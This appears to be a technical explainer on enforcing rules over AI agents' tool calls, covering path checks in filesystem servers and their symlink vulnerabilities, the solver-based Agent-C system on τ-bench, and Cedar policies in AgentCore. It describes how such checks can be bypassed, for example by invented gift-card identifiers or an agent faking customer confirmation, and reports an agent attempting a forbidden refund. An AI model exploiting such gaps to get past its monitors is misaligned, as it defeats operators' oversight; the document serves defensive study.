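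A program can detect some escapes without knowing d if the path is relative, meaning that it doesn't start at the root. Model Context Protocol's *path_security*, part of the official Python toolkit, describes a check that adds 1 to a counter for each ordinary name, subtracts 1 for each "..", and reports an escape if the counter falls below zero. The counter is 1, 0, 1 for "a/../b", so that path stays within its starting directory, but it reaches −1 at the third part of "a/../../b". The name "1.0..2.0" counts as ordinary because ".." is special only when it is a whole name.

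Two different strings can name the same file. Windows removes dots and spaces from the end of the last name in a path, but the counter ignores this. Windows and macOS also usually treat "Reports" and "reports" as the same directory. A relative path depends on the program's working directory, so the log should record the absolute path. In Python, joining "/data" and "/etc/passwd" gives "/etc/passwd", which is outside "/data", because an absolute second path replaces the first.

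### The rule over a session

Let write_file(p) record a write to path p, leaving out the file's content, and let confirm_directory(d) record that the user agreed to directory d. The rule is

always, for all p: write_file(p) → for some d: (once confirm_directory(d)) and inside(p, d)

where "inside" is an interpreted relation with the definition above. A complete policy also has to cover the other tools that change files. The Filesystem server's `move_file`, for example, has a source and a destination, and both must lie in allowed directories.

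Like the inequality in the rule about partial refunds, "inside" can only filter values of p, because infinitely many paths lie inside any directory. The author therefore has to repeat write_file(p) in the inner brackets. In MonPoly's notation, with "inside" as an assumed extra relation, the search for violations is

```
write_file(p) AND NOT EXISTS d.
  (write_file(p) AND (ONCE confirm_directory(d))
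   AND inside(p,d))
```

With "once", a confirmation lasts for the rest of the session. If the user can withdraw it, the rule should replace "once confirm_directory(d)" with

(not withdraw_directory(d)) since confirm_directory(d)

The monitor then adds a directory to its table when the user confirms it and deletes it when the user withdraws it.

| Event | Rule with "once" | Rule with "since" |
|---|---|---|
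| 1. confirm_directory("/home/ana/reports") | no violation | no violation |
| 2. write_file("/home/ana/reports/june.txt") | no violation | no violation |
| 3. withdraw_directory("/home/ana/reports") | no violation | no violation |
| 4. write_file("/home/ana/reports/july.txt") | no violation | violation |

Nested directories need more care. Suppose the user confirms "/home/ana" and later withdraws "/home/ana/private". The agent may still write to "private" under this rule, because the user never withdrew "/home/ana" itself. The user probably meant that the latest decision covering a file should count. The condition on p is then

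(for no e: withdraw_directory(e) and inside(p, e)) since (for some d: confirm_directory(d) and inside(p, d))

The formula is true if a confirmation covered p and no later withdrawal did. A monitor with finite tables can't evaluate it in this form, because infinitely many paths satisfy it after a single confirmation. But a program can store the latest decision for each directory with its event number. When the agent tries to write to p, the program finds all stored directories that contain p and follows the most recent decision among them, which for a file in "private" is the withdrawal.

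In the reference server, permissions can change during a session. Glama's *Filesystem MCP Server*, a copy of the server's documentation, explains that the client (the program that contains the model) can send a new list of directories, called roots. This list replaces all the old ones, so permission ends for any directory it leaves out. The message is not a tool call, so a log of only tool calls won't show when a permission ended. The Model Context Protocol specification deprecates roots as of its 28 July 2026 version. It describes them as guidance, and the protocol doesn't force servers to stay within them. New programs should pass directories through tool parameters, resource addresses or the server's configuration.

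It is easy to check whether a single session obeys the path rule. An agent that never writes obeys it, and once an agent makes a forbidden write, no later event can undo the violation. It is harder to determine whether several path rules can all be obeyed together, and the answer depends on what other string constraints the rules contain.

### The cost of finding the right directory

The function listed by Glama compares the path with each allowed directory in turn until it finds one that contains the path. With 10,000 confirmed directories, checking a path outside all of them takes 10,000 comparisons.

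A program can avoid most of this work by starting from the path. Although a directory contains infinitely many possible paths, a path lies inside only a few directories. The path "/home/ana/reports/2026/june/summary.txt" has six names, so its sequence has seven prefixes:

1. /
2. /home
3. /home/ana
4. /home/ana/reports
5. /home/ana/reports/2026
6. /home/ana/reports/2026/june
7. /home/ana/reports/2026/june/summary.txt

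If the confirmed directories are in a hash table, which finds an entry without searching the others, the program needs at most seven lookups. A path of n names needs at most n + 1, however many directories the user has confirmed. For 1,000 such writes, this is at most 7,000 lookups instead of up to 10 million comparisons. The program can stop at the first match under the simple rule, but it must look up all seven under the rule about the latest decision, because a more recent decision may apply to any of them.

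Sorting the directories as text and searching for the nearest earlier entry can give a wrong answer. The character "-" comes before "/" in the usual ordering, so "/home/ana/reports-old" comes between "/home/ana/reports" and "/home/ana/reports/june.txt". If both directories are in the list, the search for the file finds "/home/ana/reports-old" before "/home/ana/reports", the directory that contains it.

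A general-purpose monitor may not use the faster method. The events write_file(p) and confirm_directory(d) have no variable in common, so the monitor has nothing to match and may test "inside" for every stored directory. The logging program can help by computing the prefixes and recording each as an extra event ancestor(p, d) at the same time point as the write. The search for violations becomes

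```
write_file(p) AND NOT EXISTS d.
  (ancestor(p,d) AND (ONCE confirm_directory(d)))
```

This version only tests whether values are equal, so the monitor can use an index to match on d. The logging program now does the path computation, and an error there would make the monitor's verdicts wrong too.

### Symbolic links

Even a perfect test of the two strings can give the wrong answer if the path includes a symbolic link, which is a file system entry that the operating system follows to another path. Suppose "/home/ana/reports/latest" is a link to "/home/ana/taxes". A write to "/home/ana/reports/latest/june.txt" then creates a file in "taxes", although the same call would create it inside "reports" if "latest" were an ordinary directory.

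The two strings p and d are identical in both cases, but only the second write stays inside the confirmed directory. So no function of p and d alone can always give the right answer. The relation needs a third argument s, the state of the file system:

inside(p, d, s) is true if real(p, s) lies inside real(d, s)

where real(p, s) is the path after following all links in state s.

Links also complicate normalisation. Suppose "/home/ana/reports/latest" is a link to "/home/ana/taxes", and the path is "/home/ana/reports/latest/../june.txt". Removing "latest" and ".." from the text gives "/home/ana/reports/june.txt". But Linux follows the link before going up a directory, so it opens "/home/ana/june.txt". A tool that normalises the text before its check must therefore open the path it checked, not the original string.

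Beber found a second flaw in the Filesystem server, CVE-2025-53109, in how it handled links. The server followed each link and raised an error if the target was outside the allowed directories. But the surrounding code took any error to mean that the file did not exist yet. A new file has no target to examine, so the code then checked only the parent directory. As a result, it accepted a link to a forbidden target if the directory that held the link was allowed. Beber showed that this could let an attacker read and write files anywhere on the computer, and could also let them run code. OSV's *GHSA-q66q-fx2p-7w4m* (2025) lists the same affected versions and the same score, 7.3, as for the first flaw.

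Other developers have made related mistakes. GCVE's *GHSA-77jm-6qr9-xf3j* (2026) describes a different file server that checked the path before resolving its links. According to OSV's *GHSA-j893-m93w-jwjw* (2026), a third server, fast-filesystem-mcp 3.4.0, validated paths without resolving links at all.

The confirmed directory may be a link. For example, "/tmp" on macOS is a link to "/private/tmp". If a server resolves only the requested path, it rejects legitimate files in "/tmp/work", because their real paths begin with "/private". Glama's *index.ts*, a copy of a later version of the reference server, resolves the allowed directories at startup. If one of them doesn't exist, the server reports an error and stops.

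A monitor cannot read the state s from the trace. It could have the operating system resolve p whenever it evaluates the rule, but someone who checks the same log a week later might get a different verdict. It is safer for the tools to record real paths. The events become write_file(p, r) and confirm_directory(d, c), where r and c are the paths after following links, and the rule tests whether r lies inside c. Because the log now contains both values, the verdict no longer changes.

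As with exchange rates, the time of the lookup matters. If a program resolves d when the user confirms it, someone who later redirects the link can't extend the permission to another directory. For r, the relevant time is when the tool writes. A monitor that checks the call beforehand can only predict r, because another program may change a link before the write.

### Closing the gap between check and write

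The remedies differ mainly in how they handle this gap. In the table, "last name" means the file itself, and "parent" means a directory on the path to it.

| Remedy | Sibling directory | Link present at the check | Last name becomes a link after the check | Parent becomes a link after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct test on text | blocked | not blocked | not blocked | not blocked |
| Resolve links, then test | blocked | blocked | not blocked | not blocked |
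| Resolve, test, open with O_NOFOLLOW | blocked | blocked | blocked | not blocked |
| Resolve, test, create exclusively or rename | blocked | blocked | blocked | not blocked |
| Open with RESOLVE_BENEATH | blocked | blocked if it leads outside | blocked if it leads outside | blocked if it leads outside |

The Python toolkit's function `safe_join` resolves links and then checks whether the resulting path is inside the directory. Its documentation warns that the result holds only at the moment of the check, and recommends adding O_NOFOLLOW, an option that makes the operating system refuse to open a link, if other programs can change the directory. But O_NOFOLLOW applies only to the last part of a path, as explained by LWN, a news site about Linux.

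The reference server now takes a different precaution when it writes. In the code in Glama's *write_file*, the server first tries to create the file in a mode that fails if a file or link with that name already exists. If the name is taken, the server writes the content to a randomly named temporary file in the same directory and renames it to the requested name. Renaming replaces a link without following it. But if another program replaces the directory itself with a link after the check, the server writes and renames the temporary file at that link's target.

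Linux can close this gap by checking the path as it opens the file. Its system call `openat2` looks up the path from a directory that the program has already opened. According to the manual page *openat2(2)*, its options let trusted programs restrict how untrusted paths are resolved. With RESOLVE_BENEATH, the call fails if "..", an absolute path or a link would lead out of the starting directory. RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS refuses links anywhere in the path, even harmless ones. According to a description of the original patch, archived by Linaro, the lookup also returns an error if it detects a race, in which another program changes the directories during the lookup.

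If the server opens the directory when the user confirms it and keeps it open, the permission stays with that directory even if its name changes. If someone renames "reports" and puts another directory in its place, the server will still write to the original. A rule that compares path strings would get this case wrong unless the log also identifies the directory itself.

The user can also run the server in a container, an isolated environment in which only chosen directories exist. The server then can't reach the user's other files through a path or a link, even if its path test is wrong. The reference server's documentation shows how to set up such a container with Docker, which can also make individual directories read-only. But Docker normally fixes the list of directories when the container starts. If the user confirms directories during the session, the container can limit the possible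 damage, while the server still has to check each write against those confirmed so far.

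## How Agent-C checks each tool call with a solver

The monitors and path tests described above calculate with values already in the log. Agent-C, an enforcement system from the University of Illinois, checks each call before the tool runs. It combines the log, the agent's next call and the rules into one logical formula and passes it to the SMT solver Z3 (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*).

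An operator could instead ask a language model to check each call, but language models make mistakes with this kind of rule. In *VerAct*, Nguyen found in experiments that such checks reduced the agents' performance by 41%, and attributed 62.9% of the failures to confusion about time and 33.5% to arithmetic errors.

### Events and rule forms

An Agent-C event has four parts: the tool, its arguments, values that Agent-C reads from the tool's data just before the call, and the output. For a refund, the values read beforehand might include whether the requested card is the one the customer paid with. The output doesn't exist until the tool has run, so a rule can use outputs only from earlier calls.

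Rules have five basic forms. In the table, P and Q are tools, and φ and ψ are conditions on their arguments.

| Form | True of a session when |
|---|---|
| Forall(P, φ) | every call of P satisfies φ |
| Exists(P, φ) | some call of P satisfies φ |
| Before(P, φ, Q, ψ) | every call of P that satisfies φ has an earlier call of Q such that ψ holds for the pair |
| After(P, φ, Q, ψ) | every call of P that satisfies φ has a later call of Q such that ψ holds for the pair |
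| Seq(P, φ, Q, ψ) | some call of P that satisfies φ comes before a call of Q, and ψ holds for the pair |

Authors can combine these forms with "and", "or" and "not". For example, this rule forbids a second refund on the same invoice:

not Seq(refund(invoice = i), True, refund(invoice = j), i == j)

Agent-C translates each form into first-order logic, which has "for all" and "for some" but no temporal operators. Time becomes a number, the position of an event in the trace. Before(P, φ, Q, ψ) turns into

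for all t: (tool(t) = P and φ) → for some s < t: (tool(s) = Q and ψ)

Each Before has its own "for all t", so joining two of them with "or" can make a rule stricter than intended. For example, a policy might require every refund to have an approval for the same invoice from either a manager or the finance department. If the rule's author writes one Before for each kind of approval and joins them with "or", the rule holds only if managers approved all the refunds or the finance department approved all of them. A session breaks the rule if one refund was approved only by a manager and another only by the finance department. Kamath and colleagues' rule for reading a customer's details has this shape, since the agent may identify the customer by email or by name and postcode, but it does no harm there because the shop's policy allows only one customer per conversation.

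### One call from proposal to verdict

In one of the experiments, a simulated customer called Aarav Anderson wanted to exchange two tea kettles. The agent's model, Qwen3-8B, immediately proposed to read his order, although the policy requires the agent to identify the customer first. Agent-C handles such a proposal in five steps:

1. The model generates the tool's name and then its arguments. Agent-C checks the type of each argument and makes the model regenerate any that has the wrong type.
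2. Agent-C reads the values that the rules need from the shop's database, such as the owner of the order.
3. It adds the proposed call to the end of the trace and writes the whole trace as equations, such as tool(0) = get_order_details.
4. It joins these equations to the translated rules with "and" and passes the result to Z3.
5. If Z3 answers "satisfiable", the tool runs. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call.

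If reading the order is the first event, its position is 0 and there is no earlier position s at which the agent could have identified the customer, so the formula is unsatisfiable. After the rejection, the model identified the customer by name and postcode. When it proposed reading the order again, there was a suitable earlier event, and the agent completed the exchange.

When Agent-C rejects a call from an open-weight model, which runs on the operator's own computers, it can backtrack by deleting the call back to the tool's name and letting the model continue from there. Companies that offer closed models over the internet don't give access to each step of the generation, so with those models Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again.

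Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B. The figures for tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes, are averages for each time the agent ran the model.

| Tasks and method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Rejected tokens | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, backtracking | 4,156 | 359 | 18 | 42.1% |
| Retail, new prompt | 5,437 | 600 | 257 | 36.5% |
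| Airline, backtracking | 3,885 | 415 | 23 | 39.3% |
| Airline, new prompt | 6,522 | 899 | 498 | 36.7% |

After a set number of failed attempts, Agent-C records an error message in the trace so that it appears in the model's next prompt. If the model writes a reply instead of a tool call, Agent-C adds an end marker to the trace and has Z3 check whether the session may stop there.

### The operators in a condition

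The appendix of the paper gives the complete list of operators that a condition may use.

| Kind | Operators |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | `+`, `*` |
| Strings | `strlen` (length), `concat` (joins strings), `contains` |
| Comparison | `==`, `>=`, `>`, `<=`, `<` |
| Logic | and, or, not |

The examples also use `!=`, which a rule author can express with "not" and `==`. There is no subtraction, division or rounding, and no operator for a prefix or for extracting part of a string.

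The lack of subtraction is easy to work around, because a = t − d is the same as a + d == t. MonPoly would need the equation with a alone on one side, but a solver can use it in either form. For a discount of p percent, an author can use the earlier inequalities for rounding to the nearest cent, which need no division. Moving the subtracted terms to the other side gives

p × t + 100 × a ≤ 100 × t + 50

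100 × t ≤ 100 × a + p × t + 50

The grammar printed in the paper allows only constants and variables in a comparison, which would exclude even `a + d == t`. But the paper's rules compare outputs and database values directly, so the program evidently accepts more than the printed grammar allows.

The rule about files in a confirmed directory d is harder to express, since `contains` also finds d in the middle of a path. With d = "/home/ana/reports", a simple test for d + "/" accepts "/backup/home/ana/reports/june.txt". An author can prevent this by using the fact that a normalised path never contains two slashes in a row. Writing + for `concat`, the condition is

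contains("/" + p, "/" + d + "/")

For "/home/ana/reports/june.txt", the longer string starts with "//home/ana/reports/", so the test succeeds. For the path in "/backup", the only double slash comes before "backup", so the test fails. The root directory and the case p = d need separate conditions, and another program has to normalise the paths first.

### A refund to the original card or a gift card

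The retail policy in the experiments requires a refund to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues express this as

```
state(payment_method_same(order_id, payment)) == true
  || contains(payment, "gift_card")
```

The first line looks up the order in the shop's database and compares its payment method with the requested one. The second searches only the text of the requested identifier. The tool has no argument for the amount, so the rule does no arithmetic.

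In one test, a customer named Mia Garcia demanded a refund to "paypal_9497703" for an order she had paid for by credit card. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make this refund. Agent-C rejects the call because both parts of the condition are false. With Agent-C, the agent passed the case to a human.

| Requested payment method | Same as for the order | Contains "gift_card" | Rule | Policy |
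|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original credit card | yes | no | accepts | permits |
| Mia's PayPal account | no | no | rejects | forbids |
| A gift card in Mia's account | no | yes | accepts | permits |
| An invented "gift_card_0000000" | no | yes | accepts | forbids |
| Another customer's gift card | no | yes | accepts | forbids |
| A PayPal account with the identifier "paypal_gift_card_7" | no | yes | accepts | forbids |

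The substring test therefore doesn't enforce the word "existing". The rule accepts an invented card, though the refund tool might reject it. The two adversarial tests about refund destinations both involve PayPal, so they can't reveal the error. Two other tests use a gift card that the customer doesn't have, but in those the customer wants to change an order's payment method.

Agent-C already has a database function, `payment_method_works`, that returns true if the customer has the given payment method and can use it. Requiring it to return true, in addition to the substring condition, would exclude invented cards and other customers' cards.

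### Moving a calculation into a state query

State queries, such as `payment_method_same`, are functions that read a tool's data without changing it. The tool's developers write them in ordinary code. Agent-C determines from the rules which queries each tool needs, runs them just before the solver's check, and passes only the results to Z3.

This helps with rules that relate more than two events. The refund rule a = t − d involves an invoice, a discount and a refund, whereas Before relates only two calls. Adding another Before doesn't help, because the two cannot share the values they find. With an assumed query `invoice_total`, the author can write

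Before(refund(invoice = i, amount = a), True, discount(invoice = j, amount = d), i == j and a + d == state(invoice_total(i)))

Like "once" in MFOTL, Before accepts any earlier discount, so a second discount would again make two different refunds acceptable. The developers could instead write a query, `amount_due`, that finds the current discount and subtracts it. Z3 would then only compare the refund with the query's result, and all the arithmetic would be in code outside the solver.

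Lists also need this kind of help, because Agent-C's values are only numbers and strings. The airline in the experiments charges 50 dollars for each extra bag and 30 dollars per passenger for insurance. The amount due for n passengers, all insured, with b extra bags is

fare × n + 50 × b + 30 × n

which the language can express. But a customer can split the payment between a travel certificate, a credit card and up to three gift cards, and a list of up to five payments needs outside code to add it up.

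Mistakes in this code affect the verdict. According to its description, the query `items_exchangeable` removes duplicates from the lists of old and new items and compares their lengths. If a customer exchanges two identical kettles for two that differ from each other, the lengths are 1 and 2, so the query returns false even though the exchange is two for two. The query `payment_method_same` uses the last payment method recorded for the order, while the policy refers to the original one. These can differ if the customer changed the payment method before delivery.

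Agent-C also assumes that no other process changes the data in the meantime. A gift card could expire between the query and the refund, just as a symbolic link can change between a path check and a write.

### When a solver is necessary

All the values in the trace are known, so in many cases ordinary evaluation would give the same verdict as Z3. This is true of any rule that combines Forall, Before and negated Seq with "and", because later calls can't repair a violation of such a rule, and if there is no violation so far, the agent can obey the rule by stopping immediately.

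Kamath and colleagues also had a language model write retail rules, using instructions that explain only Before and negated Seq. MonPoly or a short program could probably have checked such rules without a solver, given the same state queries. *MENTOR* (2026) describes another system for protecting agents, which evaluates conditions directly on the arguments of a proposed call. It separately uses an SMT encoding to check whether conditions can be satisfied and to search for suitable arguments.

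Agent-C's solver becomes useful when a rule requires something to happen later. Suppose the shop limits every discount to 50, and a promised discount must be followed by one at least as large:

Forall(grant_discount(amount = a), a <= 50)

After(promise(amount = b), True, grant_discount(amount = a), a >= b)

If the agent proposes to promise a discount of 60, the trace does not yet violate a rule, because the discount could still come later. But no later discount can be both at least 60 and at most 50, so Z3 finds no solution and Agent-C rejects the promise before the customer receives it. A promise of 40 passes because a later discount of 40 would satisfy both rules. This check is a form of anticipatory monitoring.

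The search for suitable future events may never end. Take a rule that every offer must be followed by a higher one:

After(offer(amount = a), True, offer(amount = b), b > a)

No finite session with an offer can satisfy this rule, because no offer follows the last one. A solver might keep adding offers, each to follow the one before, without reaching a contradiction.

Z3 can return "unknown", and Kamath and colleagues stop each check after two minutes. Agent-C rejects the call in both cases because it accepts a call only if Z3 returns "satisfiable". It also rejects an attempt to end the session in these cases, and marks the session as having ended with an error. Rejecting unresolved checks prevents unchecked calls from running, but it can also block a call that the rules allow. If five attempts in a row reach the time limit, the customer waits ten minutes for an error message.

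### Results on τ-bench

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which one language model plays the customer and another is the agent. They used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks and added 17 adversarial tasks to each group. In the adversarial tasks, the customer wants something the policy forbids. They ran every experiment three times.

The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or one of three open-weight Qwen3 models. With Agent-C, conformance (the share of tasks in which the agent followed the specified policies) was 100% for all five models in every group of tasks. The table shows conformance for the two closed models without Agent-C.

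| Tasks | Number | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 115 | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| Airline | 50 | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| Adversarial retail | 17 | 23.5% | 70.6% |
| Adversarial airline | 17 | 47.1% | 78.4% |
| All | 199 | 77.4% | 83.7% |

The headline improvements in *Agent-C* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from 77.4% to 100% and from 83.7% to 100%, are for all 199 tasks. The project page labels them as retail results, but the improvement on the ordinary retail tasks was much smaller, about 7 or 8 percentage points.

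Utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed while keeping to the policy. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose from 76.5% to 80.5% in the retail tasks and from 42.0% to 43.5% in the airline tasks. For GPT-5, it rose from 71.0% to 73.6% in retail and from 38.0% to 42.8% in airline. Some increase is expected because a task completed by breaking a rule counts as a failure. The paper's abstract gives higher combined figures that don't match its tables. The abstract for the ICLR 2026 conference, also titled *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, gives figures that match the tables, with utility rising from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5.

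Kamath and colleagues also tested two other safeguards with the Qwen3 models. AgentSpec checks calls against hand-written rules, and DynaGuard uses a second language model to judge them. The following results are for Qwen3-32B on ordinary tasks.

| Safeguard | Retail conformance | Retail utility | Airline conformance | Airline utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
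| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

An ordinary task with Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C, compared with 333 without a safeguard and 409 with AgentSpec. The smaller models slowed down more. For example, retail tasks with Qwen3-8B took 331 seconds instead of 149. These totals include the time spent generating text, repeating rejected calls and completing tasks that the agent would otherwise have abandoned. Kamath and colleagues don't report how much of the time Z3 took or how Z3's running time grew with the length of the trace.

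A Before rule compares each call with the ones before it, so a session of n calls has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare, or 4,950 for 100 calls. If the solver examined all the pairs again at every new call, it would examine 166,650 in total over the 100 calls. Agent-C uses Z3's incremental mode, which reuses earlier work, so the real number may be much lower. If the rule matches events by an invoice number, a monitor with an index needs only about one lookup per call.

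### Conformance to the written rules

Kamath and colleagues prove that every session that ends normally obeys the specification, so a result of 100% is expected if the program has no errors. They measure conformance by analysing the finished trace and describe no separate version of the policy to compare the trace with. Under the refund rule, for example, a refund to an invented gift card would obey the specification but break the shop's policy.

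The policy also requires the agent to list the details of a change and obtain the customer's explicit agreement. Agent-C represents this agreement as a call to an added tool, `action_confirmed`, with the action's name and the order number as arguments. The agent could call this tool even if the customer never agreed. Because the example rule compares only the action and the order number, the agent could also make a different change to the order than the one the customer agreed to.

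Automatic translation can introduce further errors. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the retail rules from the policy, Qwen3-8B again achieved 100% conformance, with the same utility as under the hand-written rules. But the generated rule for reading a customer's details, as printed in the appendix, is weaker than the hand-written one. It requires the agent to have identified someone by email, but not that this person be the customer whose details it reads, so an agent could identify Ana and then read Ben's details. The rule also joins six Before conditions, one for each tool that changes an order, with "or", so a session satisfies this part if any one of them holds, for instance because the agent never used that tool. Kamath and colleagues consider both versions correct and describe the generated one as having extra checks.

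Other researchers have found errors in their own rules. *Soteria* (2026), which combines verified plans with runtime checks, reports correcting wrongly encoded policies and adding missing ones during an audit of its results. The original policies can be faulty too. *SABER* (2025) reports that τ-bench's airline tasks have contradictory booking policies and that some of its retail tasks have incomplete instructions, such as a request to pay by credit card when the customer has several.

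If the rules contradict each other so that no session can obey them all, Agent-C rejects every call, so the agent does no harm but also completes no tasks.

### Compiling policies into rules

Several systems from 2026 translate written policies automatically. *MANTRA* (2026) does this to build tests for agents, and it uses a solver to compare two translations. One is a set of checks, for example that the agent must look at the inventory before it assigns a warehouse picker. The other is a model of how each tool changes the warehouse. MANTRA writes both as SMT constraints for sessions of at most h steps, and the solver looks for a session that passes the checks but is impossible in the model. If it finds one, at least one of the translations needs correction. The limit h stops the search from continuing to ever longer sessions, but the solver can miss a problem that takes more than h steps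 to appear.

*Sapien* (2026) expresses policies as patterns of tool calls that can store an argument and compare it with later ones. Like Agent-C, Sapien permits a call only if the session so far could be the beginning of a permitted session.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements, though its system uses no solver. A language model extracts rules from a policy document, a fixed program checks them, and the system then applies them to each call. Yu, Kim and Choi tested the system on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with a 26-billion-parameter model as the agent. Their figures count calls that change data, whereas Agent-C's count whole tasks.

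| Tasks | Calls that broke a rule without NOMOS | With NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Retail | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |

Each decision takes microseconds. Yu and colleagues checked the calls against a separate reference version of the policy, so a mistake in the compiled rules could show up as a violation. Their remaining 2.6% and 6.9% are therefore more informative about translation errors than Agent-C's 100%.

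The checking program repaired or rejected 37% of the extracted airline rules and 13% of the retail rules because they could not work. For example, the model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform the authentication. A solver that only checks whether some session satisfies this rule would miss the problem, because a session with no tool calls satisfies it. The solver can detect the error if the rule's author adds a requirement that the agent use an authentication tool at least once.

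## How Cedar limits its rules so that they can be analysed

Agent-C accepts rules that its solver may fail to decide, and rejects the call when that happens. Cedar, an open-source authorization language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), excludes such rules. Developers use it to specify who may do what to which resource. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cedar* that the more a policy language can express, the harder it is to evaluate quickly and to analyse precisely. They therefore chose Cedar's operations so that a solver can always determine, for example, whether two sets of policies allow the same requests.

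AWS also applies Cedar to agents. Its AgentCore Gateway receives an agent's tool calls and checks each one against Cedar policies before passing it to the tool. This feature has been generally available since 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

A Cedar request has a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource and a record of further data called the context. Each policy either permits or forbids requests. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit policy applies to it and no forbid policy does, so it denies a request to which no policy applies. In AgentCore, each tool is an action, and the call's arguments are in `context.input`.

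### Numbers and strings

The following table lists the main types and what a policy can do with them.

| Type | Values | Operations | Not available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | whole numbers from −2⁶³ to 2⁶³ − 1 | `+`, `-`, `*`, comparison | division |
| Decimal | numbers with up to four decimal places | comparison | all arithmetic |
| String | text | equality, `like` with the wildcard `*` | joining, regular expressions |
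| Set | unordered values without repetition | tests for members | adding up the members |

According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, AgentCore turns a JSON integer into a Long and a JSON number into a Decimal. Decimals avoid the rounding errors of binary floating point, but a policy can't subtract one from another, so a refund rule that subtracts needs a tool that reports amounts in whole cents.

If a calculation leaves the range of a Long, Cedar raises an error and ignores the whole policy. The list of data types from Cedar warns that a forbid policy may then fail to block a request. Suppose the shop permits refunds in general but forbids any above 80% of the invoice total:

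100 × amount > 80 × total

For a refund of 10¹⁷ cents, the left side is 10¹⁹, which exceeds the maximum of about 9.2 × 10¹⁸ and causes an error. Cedar therefore ignores the forbid policy, and the general permit allows the refund. Writing the limit as a permit policy with "≤" is safer, because an error then leaves the request without a permit.

Cedar's validator, which checks the types in a policy, doesn't detect overflow. According to Cedar's list of operators, it accepts even `9223372036854775807 + 1`. The solver-based analysis can detect overflow. One of its checks, described in Cedar's code documentation, either shows that a policy never causes an error or returns a request on which it does.

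The wildcard `*` in a `like` pattern stands for any number of characters of any kind. Cedar has no wildcard for a single character or for digits only. If invoice numbers consist of "A" and two digits, the pattern "A*" also accepts "A17-copy". A policy can accept only the valid invoice numbers by listing all hundred in a set, but if they could be any length, the list would have to be infinite.

### A refund policy and a path policy

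This AgentCore policy permits a refund if the amount equals the total minus the discount. The text "shop-gateway" stands for the gateway's full identifier.

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
) when {
  context.input.amount ==
    context.input.total - context.input.discount
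};
```

All three numbers come from the call itself. For invoice A17, with a total of 12,000 and a discount of 1,500, the policy gives these results:

| Call | Amount | Total | Discount | Policy | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right refund | 10,500 | 12,000 | 1,500 | permits | yes |
| 50 cents too much | 10,550 | 12,000 | 1,500 | rejects | yes |
| Invented total | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 | permits | no |
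| Right refund, second time | 10,500 | 12,000 | 1,500 | permits | no |

The policy catches subtraction errors but not a false total. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* distinguishes between two sources of data in a request. Facts about the user, such as a customer's tier, come from a signed login token that the language model can't change, while the model itself supplies the tool's arguments.

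The path policy uses a wildcard:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"FileTool___write_file",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
) when {
  context.input.path like "/home/ana/reports/*"
};
```

The pattern keeps out "/home/ana/reports-old" but matches "/home/ana/reports/../taxes/june.txt", because `*` can stand for text that contains slashes and dots. If no earlier program normalises the path, the author can add an exception:

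```
unless {
  context.input.path like "*/../*" ||
  context.input.path like "*/.."
}
```

These two patterns catch every ".." in a path that starts with "/home/ana/reports/". The policy still accepts a symbolic link that leads out of the directory, because the link is not visible in the path's text.

The directory must also be written into the policy, because in Cutler and colleagues' grammar the pattern after `like` must be fixed text. The pattern therefore can't contain a directory that the user confirms during the session. An operator could list every directory a user might confirm, but AWS's *Limitations* gives a maximum of 10 KB per policy. A condition like the one above takes about 50 characters, so one policy has room for about 200 directories.

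### From a policy to a formula

To analyse a policy, Cedar has to consider every possible request. It does this in four steps:

1. It replaces the values in the request by unknowns of the right type. The amount, for example, becomes an unknown 64-bit number.
2. It translates each expression into a term that stands for either a value or an error. The term for total − discount stands for an error if the result is out of range.
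3. It combines the policies into one formula that is true if some permit policy applies and no forbid policy does.
4. It adds the question and passes everything to the SMT solver cvc5. To compare two sets of policies, it looks for a request that one set allows and the other does not.

If the formula has no solution, the two sets are equivalent. If it has one, Cedar turns the solution into a concrete request that the two sets treat differently.

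The translation is sound if every property the analysis confirms holds for all requests. It is complete if every violation the analysis reports can happen. An unsound analysis could miss a forbidden refund, while an incomplete one could report a problem that no request can cause.

An example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* shows how this helps. The stated requirement is that refunds are "limited to $500 or less", but the policy has

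context.input.amount < 500

which rejects a refund of exactly 500. Checking this policy alone reveals nothing, because it neither contradicts itself nor permits everything. But if someone compares it with a version that has `<=`, the analysis has to report that the second version is more permissive, and the only amount that shows the difference is 500.

Overflow can make two policies differ even if they look the same. Take the conditions

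amount ≤ total − discount

amount + discount ≤ total

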